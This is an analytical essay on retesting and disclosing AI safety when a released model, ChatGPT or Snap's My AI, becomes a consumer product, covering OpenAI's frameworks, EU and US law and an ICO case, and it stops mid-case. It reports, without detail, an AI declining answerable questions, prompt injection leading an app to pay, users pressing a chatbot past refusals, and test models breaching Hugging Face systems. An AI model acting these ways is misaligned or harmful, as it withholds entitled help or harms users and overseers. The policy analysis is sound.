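# Safety testing and disclosure when a released AI model is built into a new consumer product

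## What changes when a released model becomes a consumer product

A company that trains an AI model often first sells other businesses access to it through a paid programming interface (API), so they can use it in their own software. The same model, or a closely related one, only later appears in an app or feature that the general public uses directly. The company that trained the model is its developer, and the company that launches the app or feature is the product company; sometimes one firm is both. Whoever is responsible for the launch must decide whether earlier safety tests of the model still count for the new product.

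ChatGPT is the best-known case. OpenAI released the chatbot to the public on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". By then, OpenAI had been selling access to models in the GPT-3.5 series, which includes ChatGPT, for about eight months. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, an essay on a later dispute about the launch, dates their arrival on the API to March 2022.

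### How OpenAI launched ChatGPT

In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) described the chatbot as a step in "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems in stages and applying the lessons of each release to the next. It said that experience with two earlier models, the language model GPT-3 and the code-writing model Codex, had informed its safeguards. One was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rank a model's answers and the model is trained further to produce the kind they prefer. OpenAI credited RLHF with "substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs". Another safeguard was a separate filter, the Moderation API, which warned about or blocked some types of unsafe content. OpenAI expected the filter to miss some harmful material and block some harmless material. It asked users to report both kinds of error and ran a contest offering up to $500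 in API credits. It particularly wanted reports of harmful outputs in ordinary use, which implies that it did not believe its own tests had found everything.

OpenAI seems to have decided quickly to launch ChatGPT. Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, reports that a team began work on the chatbot in early 2022, but beta testers did not take to it because they were unsure what to talk to it about. OpenAI then tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions, but also ran into trouble, partly because it lacked the right data. Greg Brockman, its president, described the public release as almost a Hail Mary. Competition may have played a part. An article excerpted in Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT* reports that employees worried about rushing out an unfinished product, while the chief executive, Sam Altman, hoped to beat a competitor to market. Briefly's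 *OpenAI launched ChatGPT and doubled in size. The result was pure chaos*, a summary of another article, mentions rumours about a chatbot from Anthropic, a rival developer.

Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic*, in a passage that the software developer Simon Willison reproduces, that many OpenAI employees not directly involved, "including those in safety functions", did not realise that ChatGPT had launched. Some who did know were betting on how many people would use it in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It had a million users within five days and, by some estimates cited in MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023), 100 million in January. The remark about safety staff concerns people outside the project, which did include at least one person with a policy role. OpenAI's acknowledgements list Sandhini Agarwal,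 who worked on policy at the company, according to Heaven's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*. The passage is therefore evidence only that the launch did not pass through the whole safety organisation.

The launch also bypassed the board. Helen Toner, who was a director when ChatGPT was released, said in a May 2024 podcast interview that the board "was not informed in advance" and had learned of it on Twitter (Bloomberg, *Ex-OpenAI Director Says Board Learned of ChatGPT Launch on Twitter*, 2024). Two years later, she and another former director, Shivon Zilis, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, which relays a *Business Insider* report, Toner said she first heard of the release when an employee asked another director whether the board knew, and Zilis said the entire board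 had raised concern. Zilis is hardly a neutral witness, since she works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him. The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), but it concerned OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit form, so the verdict does not bear on how the company handled the launch.

Altman has not really contested the point. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* quotes his reply that the launch was low-key, that nobody expected what followed, and that the company had talked a lot with the board about a release plan. The essay concludes that Toner's claim is true but not clearly serious, because nobody has made public a rule or expectation that Altman broke. That may be fair to Altman, but the directors still could not have asked, before the public got the chatbot, what the staff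 had tested.

### Was it the same model?

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after Toner's departure, defended the launch of ChatGPT by writing that it was based on GPT-3.5, "an existing ai model" that had been available for more than eight months, according to Business Insider. That claim is only partly right, and how far prior availability can excuse a launch from new tests is a separate question.

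GPT-3.5 is a family of models, and Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models* lists text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and code-davinci-002 as members. OpenAI wrote only that it had fine-tuned ChatGPT from "a model in the GPT-3.5 series", without naming which. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and it changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. According to OpenAI, human trainers first wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant. The company converted the training data of InstructGPT, an earlier model for following instructions, into dialogue and mixed it with these conversations. Trainers then ranked alternative replies from the chatbot. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model that scores replies, and used the scores to adjust the chatbot, in several rounds.

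ChatGPT behaved differently from related models, and OpenAI published an example. The prompt was about Christopher Columbus arriving in the United States in 2015. InstructGPT's answer was about how excited he was to be there. ChatGPT's answer included the fact that he died in 1506, followed by an offer to imagine the visit. OpenAI chose the example, so it illustrates a difference but doesn't establish how large or common that difference is.

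The changes very likely made ChatGPT safer overall. Andrew Mayne, in a comment on Toner's interview, called it "a much more aligned and 'safe' version" of a model that was already public. But tests of the old version cannot confirm that claim about the new one. The changes also had side effects. OpenAI acknowledged that training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly, and that the trainers' preference for long answers helped make it wordy.

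It is hard to establish from outside how much testing OpenAI did before 30 November. In its launch post, OpenAI candidly lists limitations (plausible but wrong answers, sensitivity to phrasing, occasional compliance with harmful instructions, biased behaviour) but gives no test results. It claims "substantial reductions" without giving a baseline or a rate, and does not say which harms it tested for, which version of the model it tested, whether the filter was on, or what failure rate it would accept. The beta testers' feedback that Kahn reports was about usefulness. OpenAI may still have run safety tests, since companies run many that they never publish.

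OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor, had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review potentially risky models before release. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*, Toner testified that the joint board's procedures became "less slapdash" over her tenure, and that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without its approval. She also testified that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023 without the joint board's review, after Altman told the directors that no safety review was necessary. Her reported testimony doesn't establish whether the joint board reviewed ChatGPT. It does show that within a year OpenAI again faced the question of when a variant of an existing model needs a new review, and that the chief executive and a director disagreed on the answer.

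### The model and the product

A model, in the narrow sense, is a set of weights and the program that runs them. It takes in text and produces text, an image or a command. A product adds everything between the model and the user, including instructions, tools, filters and an interface. Engineers can run a model-level test by sending prompts to the model alone, or a product-level test by using the finished product as a customer would. The two tests can give different results because a launch can change both what the system produces and what harm follows from it, without changing the weights.

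The product company usually starts with system instructions, a block of text that it places before every conversation and that the user normally does not see. These instructions may set a name, a tone, a list of permitted topics or rules about what to refuse. They can affect more than style because language models are sensitive to wording. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT could claim not to know the answer to a question, then answer correctly when the question was slightly reworded. A page of standing instructions can change a model's answers at least as much as a small rewording can, so a test run under one set of instructions is weak evidence of how the model will behave under another.

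More can go wrong when a model has access to tools. A model connected to a search engine, a calendar or a payment system can act on its mistakes, and outsiders can plant text in a web page or message that makes the system follow their instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. Search alone can introduce new errors. Kahn describes WebGPT, an OpenAI research system that looked up its answers and added footnotes. It tended to accept the premise of a question and search for confirmation. When someone asked whether wishing for something could make it happen, it replied that one can "make a wish true by the power of thought". ChatGPT had no internet access at launch, so a later version with search would have needed tests that did not apply to the first.

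Memory has a similar effect over time. A product that stores details from one conversation and inserts them into the next holds personal information that the bare model never had, and its answers depend on earlier conversations. Most test prompts include no such history. Filters can make a product safer than the model inside it, but they can also be missing or weaker than the ones used in testing. A business that tests a model behind a strict filter and then launches with a looser one changes the result, even though the model stays the same.

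The interface affects what safety tests need to cover. OpenAI said the dialogue format made it possible for ChatGPT to answer follow-up questions and challenge incorrect premises. Dialogue also lets a user keep pressing and rephrasing a request until the model stops refusing, and it encourages some people to treat the system as a confidant. Tests made up of single questions don't cover either behavior.

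Price and audience are easy to leave out of a safety review, perhaps because they are not technical features. An API customer typically has a billing account, some programming skill and a commercial reason to use the model. ChatGPT users needed none of these, and they soon found new uses for it. Kahn reports that Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, had to ban ChatGPT answers because so many were plausible but wrong, and that researchers at the security firm Check Point got the chatbot to compose every phase of a cyberattack. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told Kahn that such discoveries are the reason to ship products. She said OpenAI had feared that people would use GPT-3 for political disinformation, but the most common abuse turned out to be advertising spam. Critics compared this approach to handing out loaded guns to find out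 whether people will shoot one another. On either view, the GPT-3 case is a reason not to rely on old usage data. If OpenAI guessed wrong about its first customers, their record is a poor guide to how a different and much larger public will behave.

Having more users increases the risk even if the model and its failure rate stay the same. Suppose, for illustration, that a product gives a seriously harmful answer once in 100,000 conversations. A test of 10,000 conversations would miss the fault about nine times in ten. If each user had one conversation, 100,000 users (the most optimistic bet inside OpenAI) would encounter the fault about once in total, while 100 million users would encounter it about 1,000 times.

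Those users also differ from one another. School districts in New York City, Baltimore and Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT on their networks within weeks of its release, mostly over cheating, which suggests that children were using it or soon would be. An answer about dieting or medication doses that is harmless to a programmer checking an API may be dangerous to a fourteen-year-old or to someone in a mental health crisis. A test that grades only the text will give that answer the same score for every reader.

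All these things together (who can use a model, through what interface, and with which tools, memory and safeguards) are its deployment conditions.

### Who launches, and what they can know

When a developer launches its own product, as OpenAI did, one company has the model's weights, the earlier test results and the design of the app, so it can test anything it likes. But the people who could object to the launch are not independent of the people who want it, because both groups work for the same chief executive.

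Other companies also build products on the API. CarMax, an American used-car retailer, was already running services on OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud in January 2023. Such a business can usually observe only the model's inputs and outputs, and it knows only what the developer chooses to tell it about earlier tests. The developer may know little about the product's instructions or its users. Each can assume that the other has done the testing. The business also may not control which model it runs. On 6 July 2023, Microsoft deprecated the three GPT-3.5 models named above and set their retirement for 5 July 2024, after which they would stop returning valid responses. A product that depended on one of them had a year to move to a replacement.

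Sometimes the model itself is also changed before it reaches the product. OpenAI made Codex by fine-tuning a GPT model on computer code, and GitHub Copilot, a code-suggestion tool from Microsoft, was based on Codex. The model had therefore been retrained once and passed from one company to another before programmers used it in Copilot. In such cases the product company needs to repeat the model-level tests as well as test the product, because the earlier tests were run on different weights. ChatGPT is an example of this as well as of a developer's own product, so describing it as "the same model" was too simple.

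### Safety evaluations and system cards

A safety evaluation is a planned test for harmful capabilities or behavior in a model or product. Testers choose a harm, such as advice that encourages self-harm or help with malware, and write prompts or scenarios that might produce it. They keep the configuration fixed, run the tests, and have people or another model grade the outputs. Then they compare the failure rate with that of an earlier model or with a limit set beforehand. Many companies also use red teaming, in which people or programs try to make the system misbehave. Red teaming finds faults that the planned tests did not anticipate, but it is a poor way to measure how common they are.

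A system card is the developer's public report on this work. It normally describes the model or product, outlines its training, and reports the harms tested, the methods, the results (often compared with a predecessor's), the safeguards and the remaining risks. Some cards include findings from outside testers. When a developer changes a system or adds a feature, it may publish an addendum to the earlier card instead of a new one. A card's usefulness depends on how closely the tested system matches the one people will use, so the first thing to check is the configuration, meaning the version, instructions, tools and whether filters were on. OpenAI's post for ChatGPT included a description, safeguards and limitations, as a card would, but no test methods or results.

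A company about to launch has to decide whether the new product needs new testing, given what has changed since the last tests, and whether the results must be public. Developers' own retesting rules, the law, and the claim that the model was already available all bear on the first decision. A company may test thoroughly and publish nothing, or publish an old card that describes something other than what it is launching. Without published results for the new product, outsiders can say less about whether it needed more testing. Nearly four years after ChatGPT's launch, people still argue about whether OpenAI should have told its board, and the launch post contains no test results they could use to judge whether the product was ready.

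## When the model's developer must assess it again

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, sets out the company's own rules for deciding which models are too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. It includes a test for models already on sale. The European Union, California and New York have since passed laws that address some of the same issues. These rules bind the company that trained the model and mostly concern harm on a very large scale, so they cover less than most people would expect if they wanted to know whether anyone had tested a new app.

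### OpenAI's test for a changed deployment

The latest published version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks capabilities that could lead to such harm in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). Each category has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches "High" in biology and chemistry if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. "Critical" is for threats with no ready precedent, such as those posed by a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

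An assessment can produce two documents. The Capabilities Report contains the test results and anything that affects how to interpret them. The Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could occur in a particular deployment, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the risk that remains. OpenAI notes that Anthropic has a similar arrangement.

Under Section 3.2, a launch or update falls under the framework if it could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. OpenAI's examples include every frontier model it plans to release, and agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) that substantially extend what AI can do. The example that matters most for a released model is a "significant change in the deployment conditions" that makes either report "no longer reasonably applicable". OpenAI says that enabling fine-tuning, releasing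 the weights or adding significant new features might do this.

To require a new assessment, a change must be significant and must also undermine a report. A launch that takes a model from a few thousand business customers to 100 million people is a significant change by any ordinary standard, but it may not undermine either report, because they cover weapons, hacking and AI research. OpenAI does not define "significant" or "reasonably" in section 3.2, so the only way to apply the clause is to check what each report depends on.

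The Capabilities Report should remain valid after most changes of interface. OpenAI tries to measure the most that an attacker could get out of a model, so it tests with the highest settings, the best available supporting software and a version that almost never refuses. A chat app built on the same weights will normally be weaker than the version tested. The report may not cover a product with new tools if the testers had nothing comparable. It can also go out of date even if the developer changes nothing. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use it.

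A Safeguards Report is easier to undermine. OpenAI lists several arguments that such a report might rely on, and a consumer launch can defeat some of them. One is "trust-based access", the claim that the people who get the model will not use it to cause severe harm. Opening the model to the public defeats that argument. Another argument, which addresses the risk that the model itself does something harmful, is that the model has no channel through which to act. Connecting it to a payment system may defeat that one. A report that relies on monitoring could also fail if there are more users than the reviewing staff and software can handle.

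Whether a model is safe to release can depend heavily on who will use it. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November 2026 to a small group of vetted customers for security work such as finding and fixing software flaws. If OpenAI later put that model into a public app, even with identical weights, it could hardly claim that the earlier release had settled whether the app was safe.

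### Who decides, and what OpenAI exempts

In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, makes the final decision on whether the framework applies. On the launch itself, the SAG only makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject. A committee of the board oversees the process.

This is clearer than the process Helen Toner described in her testimony about GPT-4 Turbo, in which the chief executive told directors that no safety review was necessary. Under section 3.2, SAG would make that decision if the case were ambiguous. But SAG's members still work for the company that wants to launch, and the section does not specify who must bring a doubtful case to them. A product team that considers its launch routine may never raise the question.

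A footnote to section 3.2 deals with derived models. Developers often make these by distilling a model (training a smaller one to imitate it), quantizing it (storing its weights less precisely to reduce running costs) or fine-tuning it. If the parent was below High, OpenAI will ordinarily require no additional safety measures for the derived model unless there is reason to believe that its capability has increased significantly. The footnote is about safety measures, so it doesn't quite exempt derived models from testing, but in practice it sets a presumption that the conclusion about the parent still applies.

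That presumption seems reasonable for the harms in the framework. If a model can't help a novice make a weapon, a little more training on polite conversation is unlikely to change that. If the rule had existed in 2022, it would probably have covered ChatGPT, which OpenAI fine-tuned from a GPT-3.5 model. But it would not have addressed whether the fine-tuning made the chatbot more convincing when it was wrong.

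The exemption also covers fewer important models than it did when OpenAI wrote it. In April 2025 the company reported that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. By September 2026 it had rated Astra, its newest model, Critical in cybersecurity. The footnote does not exempt a fine-tuned or distilled version of Astra, because the parent model is rated above High. OpenAI might still show that a small distilled version has lost the dangerous capability, but it would need evidence about that version.

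For models that do need safeguards, OpenAI wrote that "the majority of deployments" may need few new safeguards, and little new stress-testing, beyond those in place for earlier launches. This is reasonable in practice, because a filter that detects requests for help with nerve agents should work about as well in a phone app as it does on the API, provided the app sends every message through it. At each launch, the developer still has to confirm that the filter is switched on and receives everything the model receives, because the app may take in speech, photographs or web pages that the filter has never handled.

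### The rewrite that OpenAI has announced

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. It made this decision because its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during testing in July, and because it had found preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* describes the work as a rewrite already in progress, and The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that outside organisations will take part. It also reports that in July OpenAI dissolved the preparedness team, which had been responsible for the framework.

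Most of the changes OpenAI has described apply before release. It now isolates research systems more strictly from the internet, monitors more of the training and testing in which models use tools, and requires stronger evidence during training that models behave as intended. The statement does not cover when a released model needs a new assessment. OpenAI intends the new framework to cover models in deployment as well as in training, and to reflect "the environments in which they operate". That could lead to a stricter rule for new products, but the wording is too general to tell.

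No new version of the framework appears to have come out by early December 2026, and OpenAI has kept using the old thresholds. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, names Astra as the first model to meet the Critical cybersecurity threshold under the existing framework. CNA reports the same rating for GPT-6 Cyber two months later. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, covers protections in research, internal use and external deployment. Unless OpenAI has replaced the framework since, section 3.2 and its footnote still apply as written in 2025.

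These clauses are becoming outdated, however. OpenAI wrote in the 2025 text that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical, but Astra seems to have reached that level before an update. Anyone relying on these clauses should check for a newer version, because the published text may not describe everything OpenAI now does.

### OpenAI's second framework and the EU Code

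OpenAI explains how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026. In the accompanying post, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. But the governance framework has a much lower threshold for harm. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. It also adds two categories, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and widens the weapons category to include nuclear and radiological threats.

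The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on developers of the most capable models, which it calls general-purpose models with systemic risk. Developers can sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI as a way to show that they meet those duties. A signatory carries out a full risk assessment before it places a model on the EU market, and sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report must justify the conclusion that the remaining risks are acceptable.

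After release, the Code provides for lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points that the developer defines. These can be dates, amounts of computing power, changes in user access, or changes in the model's affordances, which are the tools, permissions and connections that determine what it can do. A developer could therefore decide in advance that moving a model from the API to a public app will trigger a round of tests, but the Code does not require it to. OpenAI commits to rather little, saying only that it "may from time to time" run such evaluations. Its possible triggers include the release of an updated model or a reason to believe that a model's risk profile has materially changed.

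Measure 7.6 of the Code requires a developer to update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification for accepting the model's risks. Further training, extra tools, a serious incident, or a change in how the model is used or built into AI systems can undermine that justification. If the cause is a deliberate change by the developer, the developer must finish the new assessment and the updated report before making the change available.

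When a developer reassesses a model, the Code lets it keep any part of the earlier assessment that is still appropriate. For example, if the developer adds web access to a text-only model, the old results on what the model knows about pathogens may still be valid, but the developer may need new tests of what the model can do with that knowledge online.

Under its own version of the rule, OpenAI would update a report if, for example, the model's "use or integrations into OpenAI's systems materially increase risk". The Code's corresponding example is not limited to the developer's own systems, which could matter when another company connects the model to something risky. OpenAI's wording is only an example, so it could still update a report because of a customer's integration, but a product company should not rely on that.

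OpenAI also records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting a model's risks might stop holding. For a planned launch, this record may be the most useful part of the system, because staff can compare the product with it line by line. If the justification assumed that the model could not make purchases and the new app lets it do so, staff can see that the justification may no longer hold without having to define a "material" change.

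OpenAI will also consider every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It will consider an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under Appendix 2.2 of the Code.

That last phrase is the closest thing in these rules to a formal version of the argument that a product uses a model people already have. To rely on it, a developer compares its model with a reference model whose risks it has already shown to be acceptable and whose design and safeguards it knows well. The developer must be unable to foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the risk in question. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. There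 must also be no known difference between the two, such as in affordances or safeguards, that would foreseeably raise the risk.

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers defended ChatGPT by saying it was based on an existing model, but that alone would not meet these conditions. The developer would have to compare the two versions and explain why their differences don't matter. It makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk, so a model can be "similarly safe" on biological weapons but not on manipulation.

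### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning. The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessment of catastrophic risk in the report. The Act defines this as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, the same figures OpenAI uses in its governance framework. The definition covers only certain causes, such as help with weapons or a model escaping its developer's control.

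SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law and does not prescribe a set of tests for each launch. Its disclosure requirement still affects testing, because a large developer that must summarise its assessment of a modified model needs an assessment that applies to that version.

The Act doesn't specify what percentage of changed weights or how much extra training makes a model "substantially" modified. Instead it requires each large developer to describe, in its published framework, how it decides when a model has been modified enough to need a new report. OpenAI has named the governance framework as its framework under the Act, but the document doesn't define a substantially modified model. Its conditions for updating a Model Report apply to models subject to the EU AI Act, and its passage on lighter evaluations refers to "an updated model" without defining the term. An outsider therefore can't use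 the framework to predict whether a fine-tuned chat version of a released model would lead to a new report in California.

It is also unclear whether a new product can count as a modified *model* if the weights stay the same. The most natural reading of the law's wording is that it can't, because instructions, memory and a new screen change only the system around the model. But the law's purpose gives some support to the argument that a model with a browser and a payment tool is different enough in effect to count.

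New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Lawmakers amended it after the governor signed it, and the amended act closely follows California's approach, so a developer will probably face much the same question about substantial modification in both states. Summaries of the bill the legislature passed in June 2025 are an unreliable guide to the amended act because they describe a different text.

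### Three launches

Suppose a developer has sold a frontier model through its API for eight months. It assessed the model before release and found it below the equivalent of OpenAI's High threshold in every category. Now it plans to use the same weights in a plain chat app, in a version of that app that can browse the web and make payments, and in a companion for teenagers that has a warm personality and remembers earlier conversations. If the developer followed OpenAI's framework, had signed the EU Code and did business in California, the likely results would be these:

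| Launch | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat app | No new assessment | Perhaps a light evaluation | No new report |
| Chat app with browsing and payments | New tests where the old ones lacked similar tools | Updated report before launch, if the tools undermine the old justification | Probably no new report |
| Companion for teenagers | No new assessment | Probably no new assessment | No new report |

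A plain chat app is the easy case. It lets the public type to a model, and the developer has already tried to measure that model's dangerous capabilities with refusals removed. The six-month review under the EU Code would be due anyway, and unchanged capabilities are a reason not to update the report. Fine-tuning the model for dialogue, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT, would make the case slightly harder. Under its footnote, OpenAI would still presume that the old conclusion holds, but the Code would require some comparison of the two versions, and the developer would have to decide whether the new one was "substantially modified" under California's law. The need for a new assessment could also change if the model had been above High and the developer had relied on vetting its customers.

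Browsing and payments are the sort of "significant new features" OpenAI had in mind. OpenAI's biological evaluations test whether a system can use relevant tools directly, for example to order precursor materials online. If the developer's earlier tests gave the model a browser and some way to place orders, much of the old report may still apply. If they consisted of written questions, the developer needs to repeat the biological and cyber tests with the tools connected. It probably doesn't need to repeat the self-improvement tests, since a shopping tool does little for AI research.

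Even here, the rules would not cover the failures that customers are most likely to meet. A prompt injection, for example, might make the app buy something or send money. Such an attack would have to take $200 from each of five million people in a single incident to cause $1 billion in losses, and from each of a billion people to reach $200 billion, about the minimum for "hundreds of billions". A fraud that emptied the accounts of 10,000 customers would be a disaster for them and the company but would fall far below both figures. A developer that repeated only the tests these rules require might never check for this kind of fraud.

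The rules may require nothing new for the companion. Its personality and memory are significant features in the ordinary sense, and its users are young, but these facts don't make a report on biological weapons or hacking less applicable. OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025 because the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm. It wrote that it would continue to study the "persuasive and relational capabilities of models", including their effects on emotional well-being, outside the framework, and that its wider safety work covers many harms below the framework's threshold. So a developer in OpenAI's position may well test a companion thoroughly, even though the framework doesn't require it.

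Harm from the companion might not meet even the lower bar in the legal documents. At the illustrative failure rate used earlier, one seriously harmful answer in 100,000 conversations, the companion would give about 100 such answers over ten million conversations. If more than 50 of them each contributed to a death, the deaths would occur in different homes over many months, and a lawyer would struggle to present them as a single incident. A faulty update that caused all of them might qualify. Even then, SB 53 limits catastrophic risk to particular causes, and bad advice to a distressed teenager does not obviously fit any of them.

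Harmful manipulation looks like a more promising ground for requiring reassessment. OpenAI defines it as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", and a companion that discouraged a lonely fifteen-year-old from ending a conversation might fit that definition. But OpenAI's examples are influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to manipulate public opinion. The company calls its approach to this category exploratory, has set no capability tiers for it, and believes that monitoring after launch may deal with such risks better than testing the model beforehand. The EU Code provides slightly stronger grounds, because signatories must also look for systemic risks outside the main categories, including risks to public health. The developer makes the first judgement itself, and it could conclude that a companion with tens of millions of young users poses such a risk, though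 that would take a fairly bold reading of the Code.

Even if one of the triggers did apply, it would not help much. If the developer fine-tuned the companion so heavily that California required a new transparency report, the report would include the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them, which parents might find useful. But its risk assessment would still be about catastrophes. The developer could meet every requirement without testing how the companion responds to a user who says she has stopped eating. Any legal duty to find that out has to come from other laws, such as those on consumer protection, children and personal data, which apply to the company launching the product.

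## What the law asks of the company launching the product

My AI, the chatbot in Snap's messaging app Snapchat, uses OpenAI's GPT technology. Snap accesses it through the API and adds its own instructions, filters and interface. In 2023 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), investigated whether Snap had properly assessed the risks of offering the chatbot to Snapchat's users, many of whom are children.

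SB 53, RAISE and the EU Code bind the developer, but data protection law also places duties on the product company. In the UK and the EU, an organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a written risk assessment, before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk to people. This duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. The ICO provisionally found that Snap shared this role with its UK subsidiary, but later concluded that the American parent was the only controller because it alone made the decisions about My AI. OpenAI was a processor, a company that handles data on the controller's behalf, so Snap had to do the assessment regardless of what OpenAI had learned from testing its model.

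The law allows one DPIA to cover a set of similar operations that present similar high risks, so a company does not need a new one for every small feature. Much of the ICO's case concerned how much a chatbot differed from anything Snap had offered before.

### How My AI reached teenagers

According to the ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), Snap began considering a generative AI feature in January 2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its first data protection impact assessment (DPIA) was dated 24 February, and it launched My AI on 27 February for subscribers to Snapchat+, its paid service. A second DPIA followed on 13 April. Snap opened the chatbot to all UK users on 19 April. It had asked the ICO in March for a meeting to discuss the chatbot, and they met on 20 April.

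Snap released My AI to subscribers first, which it told the ICO it sometimes does to see how its most engaged users receive a feature. About 35.5% of My AI's average daily users in the UK between 1 March and 18 April were aged 13 to 17. Among all daily Snapchat users in the UK, the share was about 14.5% in figures Snap supplied a year later. The early group therefore seems to have contained proportionally more children than the wider audience, which makes it a poor choice for testing whether a chatbot is safe.

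Snap also built a good deal around the model that a test of GPT alone would not have covered. When a user sends My AI a message, Snap passes it to OpenAI with some earlier messages, a note of whether the user is under 18, the user's city (if the user has allowed location access) and Snap's own instructions. Snap checks the reply against a list of terms and shows an error message if it finds one. Certain queries bring up vetted information and self-help resources instead. If its software detects that a user may want to buy something, Snap sends the query and other data to Microsoft, which generates an advertisement to include in the answer.

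### The provisional findings

The ICO first asked for the DPIA informally. Snap declined, calling it a "live document" that it was still updating, and offered instead to answer the ICO's general questions about generative AI. On 19 May the ICO formally demanded every version. Snap eventually supplied four. It had produced two of them, dated 19 May and 26 May, after the full launch.

On 6 October 2023 the ICO issued a preliminary enforcement notice proposing to make Snap stop processing UK users' data for My AI until Snap had revised its assessment and the regulator had confirmed that it complied. The ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023) warned readers not to conclude that Snap had broken the law, because the regulator had not yet heard the company's response.

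A DPIA must describe how and why the organisation will use the data, assess whether that use is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and set out measures to reduce them. The ICO provisionally found all four parts of Snap's DPIA inadequate. Snap had not clearly explained how it used messages for advertising or how long it kept different kinds of data. It also had not clearly described the sensitive information users might disclose, even though its own log of problems with My AI's answers showed people sharing details such as their ethnicity and sexual orientation.

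The regulator also thought Snap had paid too little attention to how generative AI changed what people might reveal. Snap had compared My AI with its search function and with older online query services. Someone looking for a restaurant types a few words into a search box, but the same person may tell a friendly chatbot about an illness or an argument at home. If so, an assessment of the search box is weak evidence about the chatbot's risks, even if both can do the same task.

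Snap gave most of its risk ratings as single words in a table, with no reasons. For users aged 13 to 17, it rated harm "probable", its severity "significant" and the overall risk "high". It wrote that the general risks would be "compounded" for this group, yet the two versions it completed before the launches listed no additional measures for children. It also claimed that its data policies virtually eliminated the risk that someone would track the content of conversations, but did not say what the policies were.

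The first three DPIAs relied on a notice that told users, when they first opened My AI, not to share confidential or sensitive information. Snap then moved this instruction to a support page while the product was live. The fourth DPIA mentioned the new location but did not explain the change, and Snap did not return the instruction to the opening notice until December 2023. A product team can easily make this mistake because moving a sentence can look like a minor design change, but it removes a measure that had lowered the assessed risk.

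### Snap's reply and the final decision

The most serious provisional finding, at least on paper, was that Snap had not consulted the ICO as required. An organisation must consult the ICO before it starts processing data if its DPIA shows that a high risk will remain after it has taken steps to reduce it. All four early versions of Snap's DPIA recorded the remaining risk to teenagers as "high" and "accepted".

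Snap replied that the entry was a mistake. A senior executive said in a signed witness statement that staff had met between 22 and 24 February, judged the remaining risk to children to be medium, and then recorded it incorrectly. The error went unnoticed from one version to the next. Snap called its process "careful, thorough and rigorous". It also said its detailed assessments were in internal documents that the DPIAs listed as resources.

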